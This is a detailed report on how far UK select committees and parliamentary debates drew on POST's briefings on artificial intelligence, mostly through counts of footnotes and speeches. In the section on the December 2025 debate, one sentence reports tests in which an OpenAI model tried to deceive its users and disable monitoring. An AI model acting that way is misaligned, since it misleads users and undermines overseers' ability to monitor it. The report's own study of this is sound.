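# How the UK Parliament has used POST's briefings on artificial intelligence

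## What is POST, and what has it told Parliament about AI?

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is a research office inside the UK Parliament. Its staff write short, impartial briefings on science, technology and social science for MPs in the elected House of Commons and peers in the unelected House of Lords. POST has covered artificial intelligence since at least 2020. How MPs and peers can use the briefings depends a good deal on how POST produces them and what its rules allow authors to write.

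POST's head, Oliver Bennett (2026), writes in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* that a group of parliamentarians founded the office in 1989, after decades of pressure from members for more research capacity. For three years it was a charitable foundation outside Parliament, funded by learned societies and scientific foundations. Both Houses took over the funding in 1992 and made the office permanent in 2000, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, a network of mostly European parliamentary technology assessment offices.

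POST remains small, and Bennett counts 13 permanent staff, eight of whom work on research and three on links with outside researchers. It serves both Houses but is administratively part of the Commons, in the same research department as the House of Commons Library. A Board of MPs, peers, outside experts and parliamentary officials meets every quarter to discuss proposals for briefings. POST's *About our board* lists five MPs, three of whom sit on the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, including its chair, Chi Onwurah.

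Sources disagree about how much power the Board has. According to EPTA's table, whose staff figures are out of date, the Board determines everything POST does. Under POST's *Editorial policy*, the authors and the Head of POST choose the topics and decide what goes into each briefing, and consult the Board only "sometimes". Bennett also calls the Board's role advisory, though staff take each shortlisted proposal to a Board meeting before POST announces it.

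The House of Commons Library and the House of Lords Library are separate from POST and work faster. A POST briefing typically takes three to six months. The Commons Library answers thousands of confidential questions from members each year, helps with constituency work and prepares briefings for debates. The House of Lords Library (2023) wrote a paper on AI for a single debate, on 24 July 2023. POST answers questions about its own recent publications and sends most others to the libraries. Before starting a project, POST staff also check whether a library has covered the topic or plans to.

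Under its editorial policy, POST primarily supports the select committees of both Houses, though its work is open to every member and every committee. A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or peers that takes evidence on a topic and publishes a report with recommendations, to which the Government must respond. Each committee also has its own staff, who work on its inquiries.

### How POST makes a POSTnote

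The POSTnote, the office's main product, is an externally reviewed briefing on one topic. It is limited to 3,600 words, excluding the summary, tables and charts. Bennett describes the current procedure, and the AI briefings of 2023 and 2024 may not have followed it exactly.

Members, POST's own staff and the Board propose topics. Staff put them on a long list and ask the other research teams in Parliament about overlap and likely usefulness. They then rank the proposals on four criteria: whether the work would help parliamentarians in their duties, whether it is timely, whether POST's slow, consultative method would add anything, and what the libraries have done or plan to do. *What we do* similarly describes POST's focus as topics where the evidence is new or unusually complex. After the Board discusses the shortlist, POST announces the project and invites experts to send short written contributions,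 usually over six to eight weeks.

POST fellows do most of the drafting. They are PhD students, each paid by an outside research body to spend 13 weeks in the office. POST takes about 30 a year, and a permanent member of staff supervises each one. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article for the magazine *Science in Parliament*, Devyani Gajjar credits POST's recent AI reports to these fellowships. Gajjar is POST's adviser on physical sciences and digital topics. Some fellows go to a library or a select committee instead, and one joined the Commons inquiry into the governance of AI. POST also helps to place more senior academics, called Thematic Research Leads, in Parliament for three days a week. One of the current eight covers AI.

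The fellow's 13 weeks run roughly as follows.

- **Weeks one to three.** The fellow settles the scope and reviews the literature. The review is meant to give a basic grasp of the topic and a list of people to interview, and makes no attempt to be exhaustive.
- **Weeks two to five.** The fellow interviews up to 15 people, among them academics, companies, public interest groups, civil servants and parliamentarians. If more need a hearing, POST replaces interviews with roundtables.
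- **By week eight.** Fellow and supervisor finish a first draft. Two colleagues from POST, a library or a committee then check it, mainly for impartiality and accessibility.
- **By week ten.** The draft goes to external reviewers, who include the Board, the relevant government department or regulator, and contributors with differing views. They have ten working days and may comment only on impartiality, accuracy and focus.
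- **Week 13.** The Head of POST and a professional editor go through the text. POST then publishes it online, prints copies for display in Parliament and sends it to whoever asked for it.

POST offers no conclusions or recommendations of its own. It also tells authors, in its writing guidance, to avoid emotive language and describe a range of views. A POSTnote can include a table of points that a parliamentarian "may wish to consider" when judging a policy, which is the closest it comes to giving advice.

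### The AI briefings, 2020 to 2026

POST also publishes POSTbriefs, which are more flexible in form than POSTnotes; rapid responses, which are shorter; and horizon scanning pieces, which cover issues that may reach Parliament within about five years. Its main publications on AI are listed below.

| Date | Title | Format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2020 | Interpretable machine learning | POSTnote 633 |
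| April 2021 (probable) | AI in policing and security | Online briefing |
| 14 December 2023 | Artificial intelligence: An explainer | POSTbrief 57 |
| 9 January 2024 | Policy implications of artificial intelligence (AI) | POSTnote 708 |
| 23 January 2024 | Use of artificial intelligence in education delivery and assessment | POSTnote 712 |
| 23 January 2024 | Artificial intelligence (AI) glossary | Online resource |
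| 2 May 2024 | How is artificial intelligence affecting society? | Rapid response |
| 7 October 2024 | Four pieces: AI regulation, education, creative industries, the workforce | Horizon scanning |
| 23 December 2025 | Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment | POSTnote 757 |
| 16 March 2026 | What are data centres and how sustainable are they? | POSTnote |

Most of the 2024 dates come from POST's *Digital technologies*, the office's running list of publications, which also includes the October pieces. The date of *Policy implications* comes from POST's *Ansh Bhatnagar*, an author page. The policing briefing's date is the least certain, but the December 2023 explainer links to it, so it was out by then. POST's own list dates the employment briefing to 23 December 2025, and EPTA's database entry for POST's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* (2025) gives the same month. The March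 2026 note on data centres is more about infrastructure and its environmental effects than about AI itself.

POST does not normally update its briefings after publication, so the explainer still describes the field as of December 2023. It lists Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, among the cutting-edge systems.

### What the briefings contain

Two government initiatives come up repeatedly. In March 2023 the Government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which left AI to existing laws and regulators and gave those regulators five shared principles to consider. According to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police and Police and Crime Commissioners* page, ministers also proposed a later statutory duty for regulators to have due regard to the principles. The second initiative is the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. It grew out of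 a £100 million taskforce from April 2023 and became the institute after the international summit on AI safety that November. The Government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

*Artificial intelligence* (Gajjar, December 2023), a POST explainer, uses the white paper's definition of AI as products and services that are "adaptable" and "autonomous". POST's *Interpretable machine learning* (2020) used a different definition, taken from the Government's Industrial Strategy. POST warned in both that no definition of AI is universally accepted.

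Most of the explainer is technical. Machine learning systems build a model from patterns in sample data and apply it to new data. Gajjar describes four ways of training them. In supervised learning, the examples carry labels, such as "cat" or "dog". In unsupervised learning, the system looks for patterns in unlabelled data. Semi-supervised learning uses both labelled and unlabelled data. In reinforcement learning, feedback rewards some strategies and penalises others. The explainer then covers foundation models, which developers train on very large amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks. It also covers large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which generate text by predicting likely words.

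Gajjar attributes the recent advances in AI to investment, new algorithms, and more data and computing power. Developers trained the model behind ChatGPT 3.5 on 300 billion words of internet text, and a 2020 foundation model used 600,000 times as much computing power as a noteworthy model from 2012.

The section on concerns covers a lot of ground in a few pages:

- false statements that sound plausible, known as hallucinations
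- deepfakes, and the weakness of watermarks as a remedy
- models so complex that nobody can say how they reached a result
- energy use and the supply of chips
- the working conditions of people in Kenya who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT

Gajjar cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that 7% of existing UK jobs face a high probability of automation within five years and just under 30% after twenty, but that many new jobs would also appear. Gajjar mentions existential risk only briefly, in a list of possible harms, with a footnote defining it, and again under transparency. Gajjar reports only that experts differ on if, how and when AI could reach or exceed human-level performance in most tasks.

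The passage on open-source models is typical of how POST handles a dispute. Open-source here usually means that anyone can test, scrutinise and improve the code that runs a model. Gajjar states that there is a debate, then gives the case in favour: openness helps people see how a model works, a larger community of developers can spot biases and faults, and users can tailor the model to their needs. Gajjar then adds that, for frontier AI, the Government's term for the most capable general-purpose models, "some experts have said" that openness may help malicious actors, for example in cyber-attacks on national infrastructure. The passage moves on to the cost of building such models without identifying the experts, giving their number or indicating which side has the better evidence. The treatment is slightly uneven, because the benefits appear as plain statements and the danger as somebody's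 opinion. Still, an MP on either side could quote the half that supports them, and nothing in the other half would show that POST itself disagrees.

POST covers most questions of bias and regulation in its January 2024 POSTnote rather than in the explainer. It notes that the UK had no dedicated AI legislation at the time, but that laws on data protection, equality, human rights and intellectual property already limited what people could do with AI. POST then describes the white paper's approach, followed by options for going further, all of which it attributes to "some stakeholders": mandatory impact assessments, bans on certain applications, and a right to human intervention for people who want to challenge a decision made with AI. It also records a concern that regulators lack the staff, expertise and money to regulate AI. POST does not say whether Parliament should legislate.

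In the acknowledgements, POST thanks 19 people by name, from universities, campaign groups such as Liberty, the Trades Union Congress, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research body, with three people on the list), Google and Google DeepMind. Eight of the 19, including one from Google, also reviewed the draft, as did members of the POST Board. The list includes no one from a government department or regulator, but some may have contributed without being named, because POST names contributors only with their permission.

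Gajjar's 2024 article retells some of the POSTnote's findings for a wider audience. One, from a 2019 study, is that an algorithm US hospitals used to allocate care was less likely to refer Black patients than equally sick White patients. The evidence on AI's economic effects is mixed. AI may raise productivity, but some early research links it to lower earnings in some white-collar jobs. Clerical workers, who are mostly women, look more exposed to AI than most.

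The glossary came out two weeks after the POSTnote and defines 36 terms from the explainer and the two January POSTnotes. A member or clerk can use it to check what "fine-tuning" or "frontier AI" means.

By May 2024, POST could also draw on parliamentary reports about AI. Its rapid response that month covers biased hiring software, monitoring at work, police facial recognition and copyright. It reports that the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wanted the Government to set out options on copyright, including new law if necessary, and that a working group of rights holders and AI developers had failed to agree a voluntary code. It also quotes a Commons committee's complaint that "the status quo simply favours AI developers". POST can therefore report other bodies' recommendations in a briefing, though it makes none of its own. It says very little about the overall balance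 of good and harm. It concludes that how society benefits will depend on regulation, safety measures, access, ownership, use and public attitudes, nearly the same list that Gajjar used to end both the explainer and the magazine article.

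## Did the two main select committee inquiries on AI rely on POST?

Judging by their footnotes, the two main select committee inquiries on AI hardly relied on POST. Both took place while POST was preparing its recent briefings. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (the Commons committee) published interim findings in *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) and final ones in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). In between, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (the Lords committee) published *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The three reports have 925 footnotes in total, and only one cites POST, as the source for a short description of predictive policing.

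### Which came first

Part of the explanation is timing. The table puts the inquiries next to the POST briefings they could have used.

| Date | Committee inquiries | POST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2020 | | Interpretable machine learning |
| 29 April 2021 | | AI in policing and security |
| 20 October 2022 | Commons inquiry opens | |
| 31 August 2023 | Commons interim report | |
| 13 December 2023 | Last Commons hearing | |
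| 14 December 2023 | | Artificial intelligence: An explainer |
| 9 January 2024 | | Policy implications of AI |
| 23 January 2024 | | AI glossary |
| 2 February 2024 | Lords report | |
| 2 May 2024 | | How is AI affecting society? |
| 28 May 2024 | Commons final report | |

The interim report came out three and a half months before POST's explainer, but POST had already published two relevant briefings. The first, a 2020 POSTnote, covered the problem that some AI models' results cannot be explained, which the committee called the Black Box challenge and listed among its twelve "challenges" of AI governance. The second, on AI in policing, came out two years before the committee took evidence from the Metropolitan Police. None of the interim report's footnotes, 202 by one count, cites either briefing.

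The Commons committee mostly cited its own witnesses. In the chapter that introduces the technology, 12 of the 18 footnotes cite evidence given to the committee. The other six cite Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop on AI, a Microsoft announcement and three newspaper articles. The committee cited the inquiry's first hearing, with two researchers from the University of Oxford, for the point that AI has no universally agreed definition, which POST had also made in 2020.

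The Lords committee had little time to use the newer briefings. It sent its report for printing on 29 January 2024, 46 days after the explainer appeared and six days after the glossary. Most of the drafting was presumably done by then, but the footnotes show that staff last opened some of the cited web pages as late as 25 January.

The most obvious place to cite POST was a box of ten key terms near the start of the Lords committee's report. The box includes "foundation model", "large language model" and "hallucination", all of which POST's explainer covers. The committee instead credited the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI), the House of Lords Library's paper for the July 2023 debate, and Amazon Web Services. Staff opened the three web pages used for the box on 17 December, 20 December and 17 January, all after POST had published the explainer. Those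 could be the dates of a final check, so the box may still predate the explainer.

Timing is a much weaker explanation for the Commons final report, because POST's main briefings had been out for more than four months when it was published. The committee's hearings, however, ended too early for members to use the explainer to prepare questions for any of the inquiry's 33 witnesses. The last witnesses, the Secretary of State and her most senior official, appeared on 13 December 2023, the day before POST published it.

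### Footnote 173

The one citation is in the final report's chapter on other countries' rules, where the Commons committee lists five uses of AI that the EU's AI Act will ban. One is predictive policing aimed at individuals. The committee explains this as using data and algorithms to forecast crime, with POST's *AI in policing and security* as its source (footnote 173). The footnote also dates the briefing to 29 April 2021, which helps confirm the uncertain date in POST's own records.

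The committee relied on a question-and-answer page from the European Commission for the bans themselves, citing it just before and just after POST. The chapter ends with five paragraphs of conclusions about the US, the EU and the UK's own approach, none of which mentions policing. In its discussion of bias elsewhere in the report, the committee covers a police covenant on the use of AI and a test of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition system. It cites the National Police Chiefs' Council and the National Physical Laboratory, which ran the test, but does not cite POST there.

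The chapter on the AI Safety Institute does not cite POST either. Of its 31 footnotes, 25 cite the Government or the Institute. The committee was mainly worried that companies were not letting the Institute test models before release, and cited a report by the news site Politico that only Google DeepMind had given such access. It asked the Government to say which models the Institute had tested and to name any developer that had refused. None of POST's main AI briefings was about the Institute, so the committee had little from POST to cite.

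### What the committees cited instead

The two later reports drew on quite different material. The hand counts below cover all 294 footnotes in the Commons final report and the first 429 in the Lords report, which run up to the last page of its final chapter.

| Footnotes that cite | Commons final report | Lords report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence given to the committee | 28 | about 270 |
| The other committee's AI report | 2 | 2 |
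| A parliamentary library | 0 | 3 |
| POST | 1 | 0 |

The largest group of footnotes in the Commons final report, about 105, cites UK government documents. Of these, 31 cite the Government's February 2024 response to its white paper consultation. The committee's job is to examine government policy, so it is often scrutinising the government documents it cites, and the number of citations should not be read as deference to ministers. About a dozen footnotes cite the *Financial Times*.

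The Commons committee relied on its witnesses more than the figure for evidence suggests, because another 24 footnotes cite the interim report, which had already drawn on the witnesses' evidence.

The Lords committee relied mainly on the evidence it took. It heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written submissions. The Alan Turing Institute's submission alone appears in 16 footnotes. For general background, the committee often used a discussion paper on frontier AI that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had published before the November 2023 safety summit. About ten footnotes cite that paper, which is probably the source in the report most like POST's explainer.

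The committee wrote that it wanted to "build on rather than recap the extensive literature on AI". It gave four examples: an earlier Lords report on AI, the Commons interim report, the frontier AI paper and the National AI Strategy.

The Lords committee did use Parliament's other research services. Besides the box of key terms, it cited the Lords Library on the harm AI might do to society, and the Commons Library on equality impact assessments and deaths from terrorism. So a habit of citing only outside sources can't explain the absence of POST. The Commons final report cites neither library.

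In several places the Commons committee covered the same ground as POST and used something else:

- **Energy use.** It cited the technology site The Verge, an OECD article on water consumption and Microsoft's 2024 environmental report.
- **Unexplainable models.** It cited the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety, along with the Lords committee.
- **Jobs.** It cited an essay by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson for the International Monetary Fund.
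- **Open-source models.** It cited press coverage, the Lords committee and the Competition and Markets Authority.

Some of these sources were newer than POST's briefings. Microsoft's report came out on 15 May 2024, eight days before the committee agreed its own. Other sources gave more direct evidence than a briefing that summarises other people's work.

The committee could also hear directly from many of the people POST consults. Liberty, the Trades Union Congress, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Google and Google DeepMind all contributed to POST's January 2024 POSTnote and sent written evidence to the Commons inquiry.

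#### From evidence to recommendations

Witnesses also made proposals, which POST does not do, and some of these appear in the committees' reports. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company that develops openly available models, asked the Government to make open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective. The Lords committee recommended that the Government make market competition "an explicit policy objective". John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, suggested that the Law Commission look at who is liable when a business customises somebody else's model. The committee recommended a Law Commission review of liability. BT wanted developers to publish a standard summary of each model, known as a model card, and the committee called for a consistent approach to model cards.

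The Commons committee's final report contains a similar case, involving an article rather than a witness. Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm, had suggested a national data bank with data from the BBC, government departments and universities. The committee cited the firm's article and then recommended its own National Data Bank, to give start-ups access to data from the NHS, the BBC and the Government's open data site. Neither committee says outright where it got these ideas, but the wording or detail matches closely. Nothing comparable connects a POST briefing to a recommendation in either report.

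The committees also gathered facts themselves. POST had recorded a concern about regulators' capacity, and the Lords committee wrote to ten regulators to ask about their staff. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had 60 data scientists and machine learning experts, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission had no data scientists or AI governance specialists. The committee also learned that the Government's central team for supporting regulators had 23 people, and concluded that the Government was setting it up too slowly.

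The Commons committee addressed the same problem by looking at regulators' funding. It divided the £10 million that the Government had announced for them among the 14 that ministers had asked for AI plans. Each share came to about 0.0085% of Microsoft's reported annual turnover in the UK. The committee called the funding "clearly insufficient".

POST's explainer mentions existential risk only briefly and takes no side, whereas the Lords committee questioned people who disagreed about it and then made its own estimate. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from large language models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that such models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were part of the puzzle. He could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years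 to develop the missing abilities. The committee judged existential harm almost certain not to happen within three years and highly likely not to happen within ten.

That forecast may not hold up, and the ten-year part looks too confident given how fast AI has moved since. But members wanted a judgement to put to ministers, and they had named experts to base it on.

### Staff and advisers

POST's closest connection to either inquiry may be Ethan Attwood, a POST fellow. The Commons committee's final report lists him among the committee's ten current staff in May 2024. The staff list in the interim report has no POST fellow.

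It is hard to say how much this means for the AI report. The list covers everyone then working for the committee and doesn't show who worked on what. In the same parliamentary session, the committee also published reports on bacteriophages (viruses that kill bacteria) and insect decline. If Attwood was on a standard 13-week placement, it began no earlier than late February 2024, after the last AI hearing. That would leave time to help with research or drafting, but the report doesn't credit any passage to a member of staff. Any such help would have come from a person on loan from POST rather than from a POST briefing.

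The committee had its own research capacity. Three of its ten staff were committee specialists, and two more specialists had worked for it earlier in the inquiry. Nobody from POST appears among the inquiry's witnesses or in its list of written submissions.

The Lords committee had a smaller team. Its report names three people who worked on the inquiry: a clerk, a policy analyst and an operations officer. None was a POST fellow. The committee also had a specialist adviser, Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer science professor. Because he could explain how language models work, members may have needed an introductory briefing less. The Commons final report names no specialist adviser.

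### When POST cited the committees

The Lords committee cited the Commons committee's interim report twice, once as part of the existing literature and once for readers who wanted a wider review of AI governance. In May 2024, the Commons committee cited the Lords report twice, once on unexplainable models and once on open-source technology.

POST also drew on committee work. Its rapid response of 2 May 2024 reported the Lords committee's recommendation on copyright. It also quoted a Commons complaint about the status quo, which can't have come from the final report on AI governance because that was published 26 days later.

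The copyright item was well timed. The Lords committee had allowed until spring 2024 for voluntary talks between rights holders and AI developers. After that, it wanted the Government to prepare to settle the dispute, by changing the law if necessary. By the time POST repeated the recommendation to members, the talks had failed and the deadline had arrived.

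## Do MPs and peers cite POST when they debate AI?

MPs and peers do not appear to cite POST when they debate AI. The best evidence comes from three debates: one on AI in general in the Commons in June 2023, one on the Lords committee's report in November 2024, and one on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, in December 2025. Hansard, the official record of debates, shows that 37 people spoke in them and none mentioned POST, by its initials or its full name, or a POSTnote.

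The opening speeches of three other debates give the same result.

| Debate | Speeches counted | Speeches naming POST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 May 2023, Commons: AI strategy and ethics | Opening speech | 0 |
| 29 June 2023, Commons: artificial intelligence | All 9 | 0 |
| 24 July 2023, Lords: advanced AI | First 3 | 0 |
| 22 March 2024, Lords: Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill | First 4 | 0 |
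| 21 November 2024, Lords: large language models | All 12 | 0 |
| 10 December 2025, Westminster Hall: AI safety | All 16 | 0 |

Two web searches for speeches that name POST alongside AI also found none, but this is much weaker evidence because a search engine can easily miss one line in a long debate. Debates on policing, health, education or jobs may well include a mention.

Even Chi Onwurah, whom POST now lists as a Board member, did not mention POST when she intervened three times during the opening speech of the December 2025 debate. She spoke about regulation and the work of select committees, including the one she chairs.

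### What speakers cited instead

In 2023, POST had little recent work on AI for members to cite. Darren Jones, the Labour MP who opened the May debate, read out a definition of AI from Google (Hansard, *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework*, 2023). He then sorted AI into four types, from machines that follow fixed rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to self-aware machines, which he said did not exist. POST had defined AI in its 2020 POSTnote, but that was nearly three years old and covered a narrower subject.

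Five weeks later, according to Hansard, two MPs quoted ChatGPT. Dawn Butler read out a letter ChatGPT had written to constituents about the dangers of AI. Jo Gideon compared its answer to a question about asylum seekers with the Home Secretary's. Another MP, Robin Millar, said he had bet himself that at least two colleagues would quote the chatbot.

MPs also cited more conventional sources. Matt Warman, who had secured the debate, recommended a paper by Professor Adams-Prassl of Oxford on regulating software that manages workers. Gideon cited polling by the YMCA on how young people expected AI to affect their careers. Greg Clark, who then chaired the Commons committee, drew on the evidence it was taking for its inquiry.

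Clark and Butler, who sat on the same committee, disagreed about police facial recognition. Clark said a National Physical Laboratory study had found no evidence of racial bias in the Metropolitan Police's system. Butler replied that the force's own report did show bias, particularly in identifying Black and Asian women. Neither mentioned POST, though its 2021 briefing on AI in policing covered a closely related subject. I doubt the briefing would have helped much, because a general briefing could not have settled their disagreement about what tests of one system had found.

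#### The 2024 debates

POST had published more about AI by March 2024, when a Bill to create an AI authority had its second reading, the first full debate on its principles. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had introduced the Bill, which would have the authority look for gaps between existing regulators. POST's *Policy implications of artificial intelligence (AI)*, which covers much the same subject, had come out ten weeks before the debate.

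Lord Holmes thanked the organisations that had sent him briefings, without listing them. The sources he named in Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024) were mostly outside Parliament. He cited PwC on AI's effect on the world economy, the Alan Turing Institute on how many government services could benefit from automation, and the Ada Lovelace Institute on gaps in regulation.

A later speaker complained that he had looked in the Government's white paper for a list of regulators and what each one covers, but never found one. He asked who was in charge in schools, and gave the answer he had found on Google, the Department for Education. He also asked who was looking at the use of AI for marking and testing. Two months earlier, POST had published a POSTnote on AI in teaching and assessment, which was an obvious place to look, though it might not have answered his question.

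By the Lords debate that November, POST's explainer had been out for eleven months and its short pieces on AI in the workplace, AI regulation and the creative industries for six weeks, so timing doesn't explain why peers relied on other sources. They were there to discuss the Lords committee's report, so it was natural for them to rely on that report and its witnesses.

Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) shows how closely some peers had read the committee's report. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, cited the paragraphs on existential risk by number and objected that the committee had given the subject only seven of the report's 259 paragraphs. He also described a conversation with Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher who had just won a Nobel prize, in which Hinton's only good news was that it was a good time to be 76.

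Other peers brought in material of their own:

- **Copyright.** Baroness Featherstone quoted the committee's witnesses and a briefing from the industry body UK Music.
- **Computing power.** Baroness Wheatcroft cited Professor Zoubin Ghahramani's 2023 review of the UK's computing capacity.
- **Health data.** Lord Tarassenko, a director of a healthcare AI company, used the Sudlow review, which had come out two weeks earlier.

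Two of the speeches dealt with matters that POST's explainer was written to address. Lord Kamall, who has an engineering degree, explained from first principles how language models predict sequences and why they produce false statements, and cited a remark by an unnamed AI expert. Lord Knight of Weymouth said that most peers left technology to a small group of "usual suspects", and recommended the committee's report to colleagues who wanted to improve their AI literacy.

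#### The 2025 debate on AI safety

The December 2025 debate shows that members are willing to credit a briefing aloud. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened it, thanked two people from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. He also urged every MP to read the briefing PauseAI had sent them (Hansard, 2025).

Mohamed also credited the House of Commons Library with the finding that data centres use 2.5% of the UK's electricity, so the absence of POST is not due to a general reluctance to name Parliament's own researchers.

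POST published briefings on two of Mohamed's topics slightly too late for him to cite them. He said up to 8 million UK jobs were at risk from automation, and attributed this only to "independent analysis". POST's POSTnote on AI and employment came out 13 days later, and its briefing on data centres the following March.

Most of the other named sources were research institutes and charities. Anneliese Dodds cited research by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes that found 72% of the public would be more comfortable with AI if it were properly regulated. Ben Lake cited tests by Apollo Research in which an OpenAI model tried to deceive its users and disable monitoring. Emily Darlington took examples from the Molly Rose Foundation of chatbots giving children dangerous advice.

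In all these debates, speakers mostly used sources for a striking fact or an expert's authority. They used them for definitions much less often, and the clearest case is the definition that Jones read out.

### What members said about the AI Safety Institute

Speakers seldom gave a source for what they said about the AI Safety Institute. When they did, it was usually the Government or the Institute itself.

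In November 2024 Baroness Healy quoted the Secretary of State's plan to turn the Institute from part of a government department into a more independent body. The science minister, Lord Vallance, said that the Institute had tested models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic before and after release. He cited its report, published that week, on tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This partly answered the Commons committee's complaint six months earlier that companies were withholding unreleased models.

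The December 2025 debate was more critical. Shockat Adam, an independent MP, argued that the renamed AI Security Institute had also narrowed its remit, moving away from algorithmic bias, discrimination and freedom of expression to concentrate on cyber-crime, biological threats and national security. Victoria Collins, for the Liberal Democrats, thought the new name undermined safety and security. Mohamed complained that the Institute still depended on the goodwill of AI companies. None of the three cited a source for these claims.

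The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the Institute had tested more than 30 models and that companies used its findings to strengthen their safeguards. He did not respond to the point about its remit. An impartial account of what, if anything, the Institute had stopped doing would have helped both sides, but POST had not written one.

The count of 37 speeches does not cover 2026, when the Institute and AI legislation both came up again. In January, Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick asked when the Government would legislate on superintelligence, and referred to warnings of human extinction from "experts" without naming any (Hansard, 2026). In May, an MP asked how the Government was ensuring responsible AI development, and Narayan listed the Institute first among three answers, according to Hansard.

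### Could POST's work have reached speeches through the libraries?

A member might unknowingly use POST's work by taking a fact from a Library briefing that got it from POST. The Lords debate of July 2023 is a good place to look for this because the House of Lords Library (2023) wrote a briefing for it.

POST's name does not appear in the text of that briefing. The Library took its definitions of machine learning and other terms from the House of Commons Library, which had drawn on research from Stanford University. It also printed ChatGPT's definitions for comparison, with a warning that such systems sometimes invent things. It used a *Forbes* article by the futurist Bernard Marr for the black box problem, the subject of POST's 2020 POSTnote.

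The speeches overlap with the Library's briefing where both draw on a report by Tony Blair and William Hague, which called AI "the most important technology of our generation". Lord Ravensdale used the same words when he opened the debate, and later referred to the report's proposal for a national AI laboratory. Lord Browne of Ladyton asked about its recommendation that the Government's AI taskforce should report directly to the Prime Minister. Both peers named Blair and Hague, so they may have read the report itself rather than the Library's summary.

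Lord Browne also mentioned "briefings we all received" before the debate (Hansard, 2023). He said they raised concerns about the use of AI in policing and justice, particularly in pursuing alleged benefit fraud. POST had written about policing, but so had many campaign groups, and nothing in his wording or figures suggests he meant POST's briefings.

A speaker who quotes a figure that appears in a POST briefing may have found it elsewhere. For example, the Library quoted a PwC estimate of job automation five months before Gajjar used it in POST's explainer. If an MP had quoted the estimate in 2024, it would have been impossible to tell whether it came from the Library, POST or PwC itself. None of the 37 speakers used it. Lord Holmes quoted PwC in March 2024, but for a different estimate, that AI would raise global GDP by 14% by 2030.

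The Commons Library's *Artificial intelligence: A reading list* (August 2024) is a more promising place to look, because POST had published its main AI briefings by then. The web page introducing the list does not mention POST, but the list itself is a separate document. The Library has linked to POST's work in the past, so the list may well include some of it, but that alone would not show that an MP or peer had used it.

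Another similarity in the introduction did not come from POST. The Library used pictures of dogs and cats to explain how people train AI on labelled examples, as POST's explainer had, but it credited the example to IBM. In the December 2025 debate, Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, described training a system on 5,000 pictures of a cat and said that he had studied the same technology at university. Cats are a stock example in machine learning, so a mention of them is not enough to show that someone used POST's work.

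POST's briefings could also reach debates through MPs' staff. The website w4mp, which is for people who work for MPs, directs readers to POST's briefing on AI and employment. A researcher could take a fact from it for a speech, and Hansard would show the source only if the MP named it. This can't have happened in the six debates counted here, because they all took place before POST published the briefing.

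## How much influence did POST have, and what limited it?

POST probably did not change what either committee recommended about AI. It may have helped some members and their staff understand the technology better, but nobody appears to have measured this. Most of the published figures on who reads POST's work are more than ten years old.

A briefing can influence Parliament in at least three ways. It can change a decision, for example if a committee drops a recommendation after learning that a technique doesn't work. It can change how a member understands a subject, without affecting any particular decision. Or it can give a member support for a view they already held.

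Counting citations misses most changes in understanding. A member can read a briefing and ask a better question months later without mentioning the briefing. POST also does work that nobody would normally cite. It offers select committees informal advice, oral briefings, data analyses and background papers at any stage of an inquiry, according to an undated POST page. In *Social science research in Parliament* (2018), Caroline Kenny, then a researcher at POST, also lists training and briefings written on request.

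The work of fellows lent to committees is even harder to trace. LCAB, a biodiversity research centre at the University of York, says one of its researchers spent a three-month POST fellowship as a specialist for the Environmental Audit Committee. Committee specialists help write the briefing papers that members use at hearings. If Ethan Attwood had a similar job with the Commons committee, his work would have gone out under the committee's name.

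Even people close to POST don't always mention it. POST now lists Lord Ravensdale as vice-chair of its Board. He opened the July 2023 Lords debate on advanced AI without mentioning POST, though he may not have been on the Board then.

Citations can also exaggerate a briefing's effect on decisions, because an author may add a source after settling the argument. The committees' one citation of POST, footnote 173, supports a short description of predictive policing in the Commons committee's report. The committee could easily have found another source for it, and the briefing probably didn't change any recommendation, since the chapter's conclusions don't mention policing. At most, the footnote shows that someone working on the report knew about the briefing and trusted it.

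### What studies of Parliament have found

The most detailed study, *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (Kenny, Rose and colleagues, 2017), comes from POST itself. The researchers surveyed 125 MPs, MPs' staff and parliamentary staff and interviewed 62 people, 30 of whom had also taken the survey, for a total of 157 people. They also followed two select committees and two bills. They interviewed peers but could not survey them. Three of the five authors worked for POST or had run it, so they had no obvious reason to play down its importance.

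They asked 107 people to pick the sources of research they used most regularly from a list of 15.

| Source | MPs (23) | MPs' staff (32) | Parliamentary staff (52) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POST | 22% | 13% | 13% |
| Commons Library | 78% | 78% | Not in top five |
| Academic sources | 48% | 44% | 90% |
| Specific organisations, such as charities | 87% | 53% | 64% |

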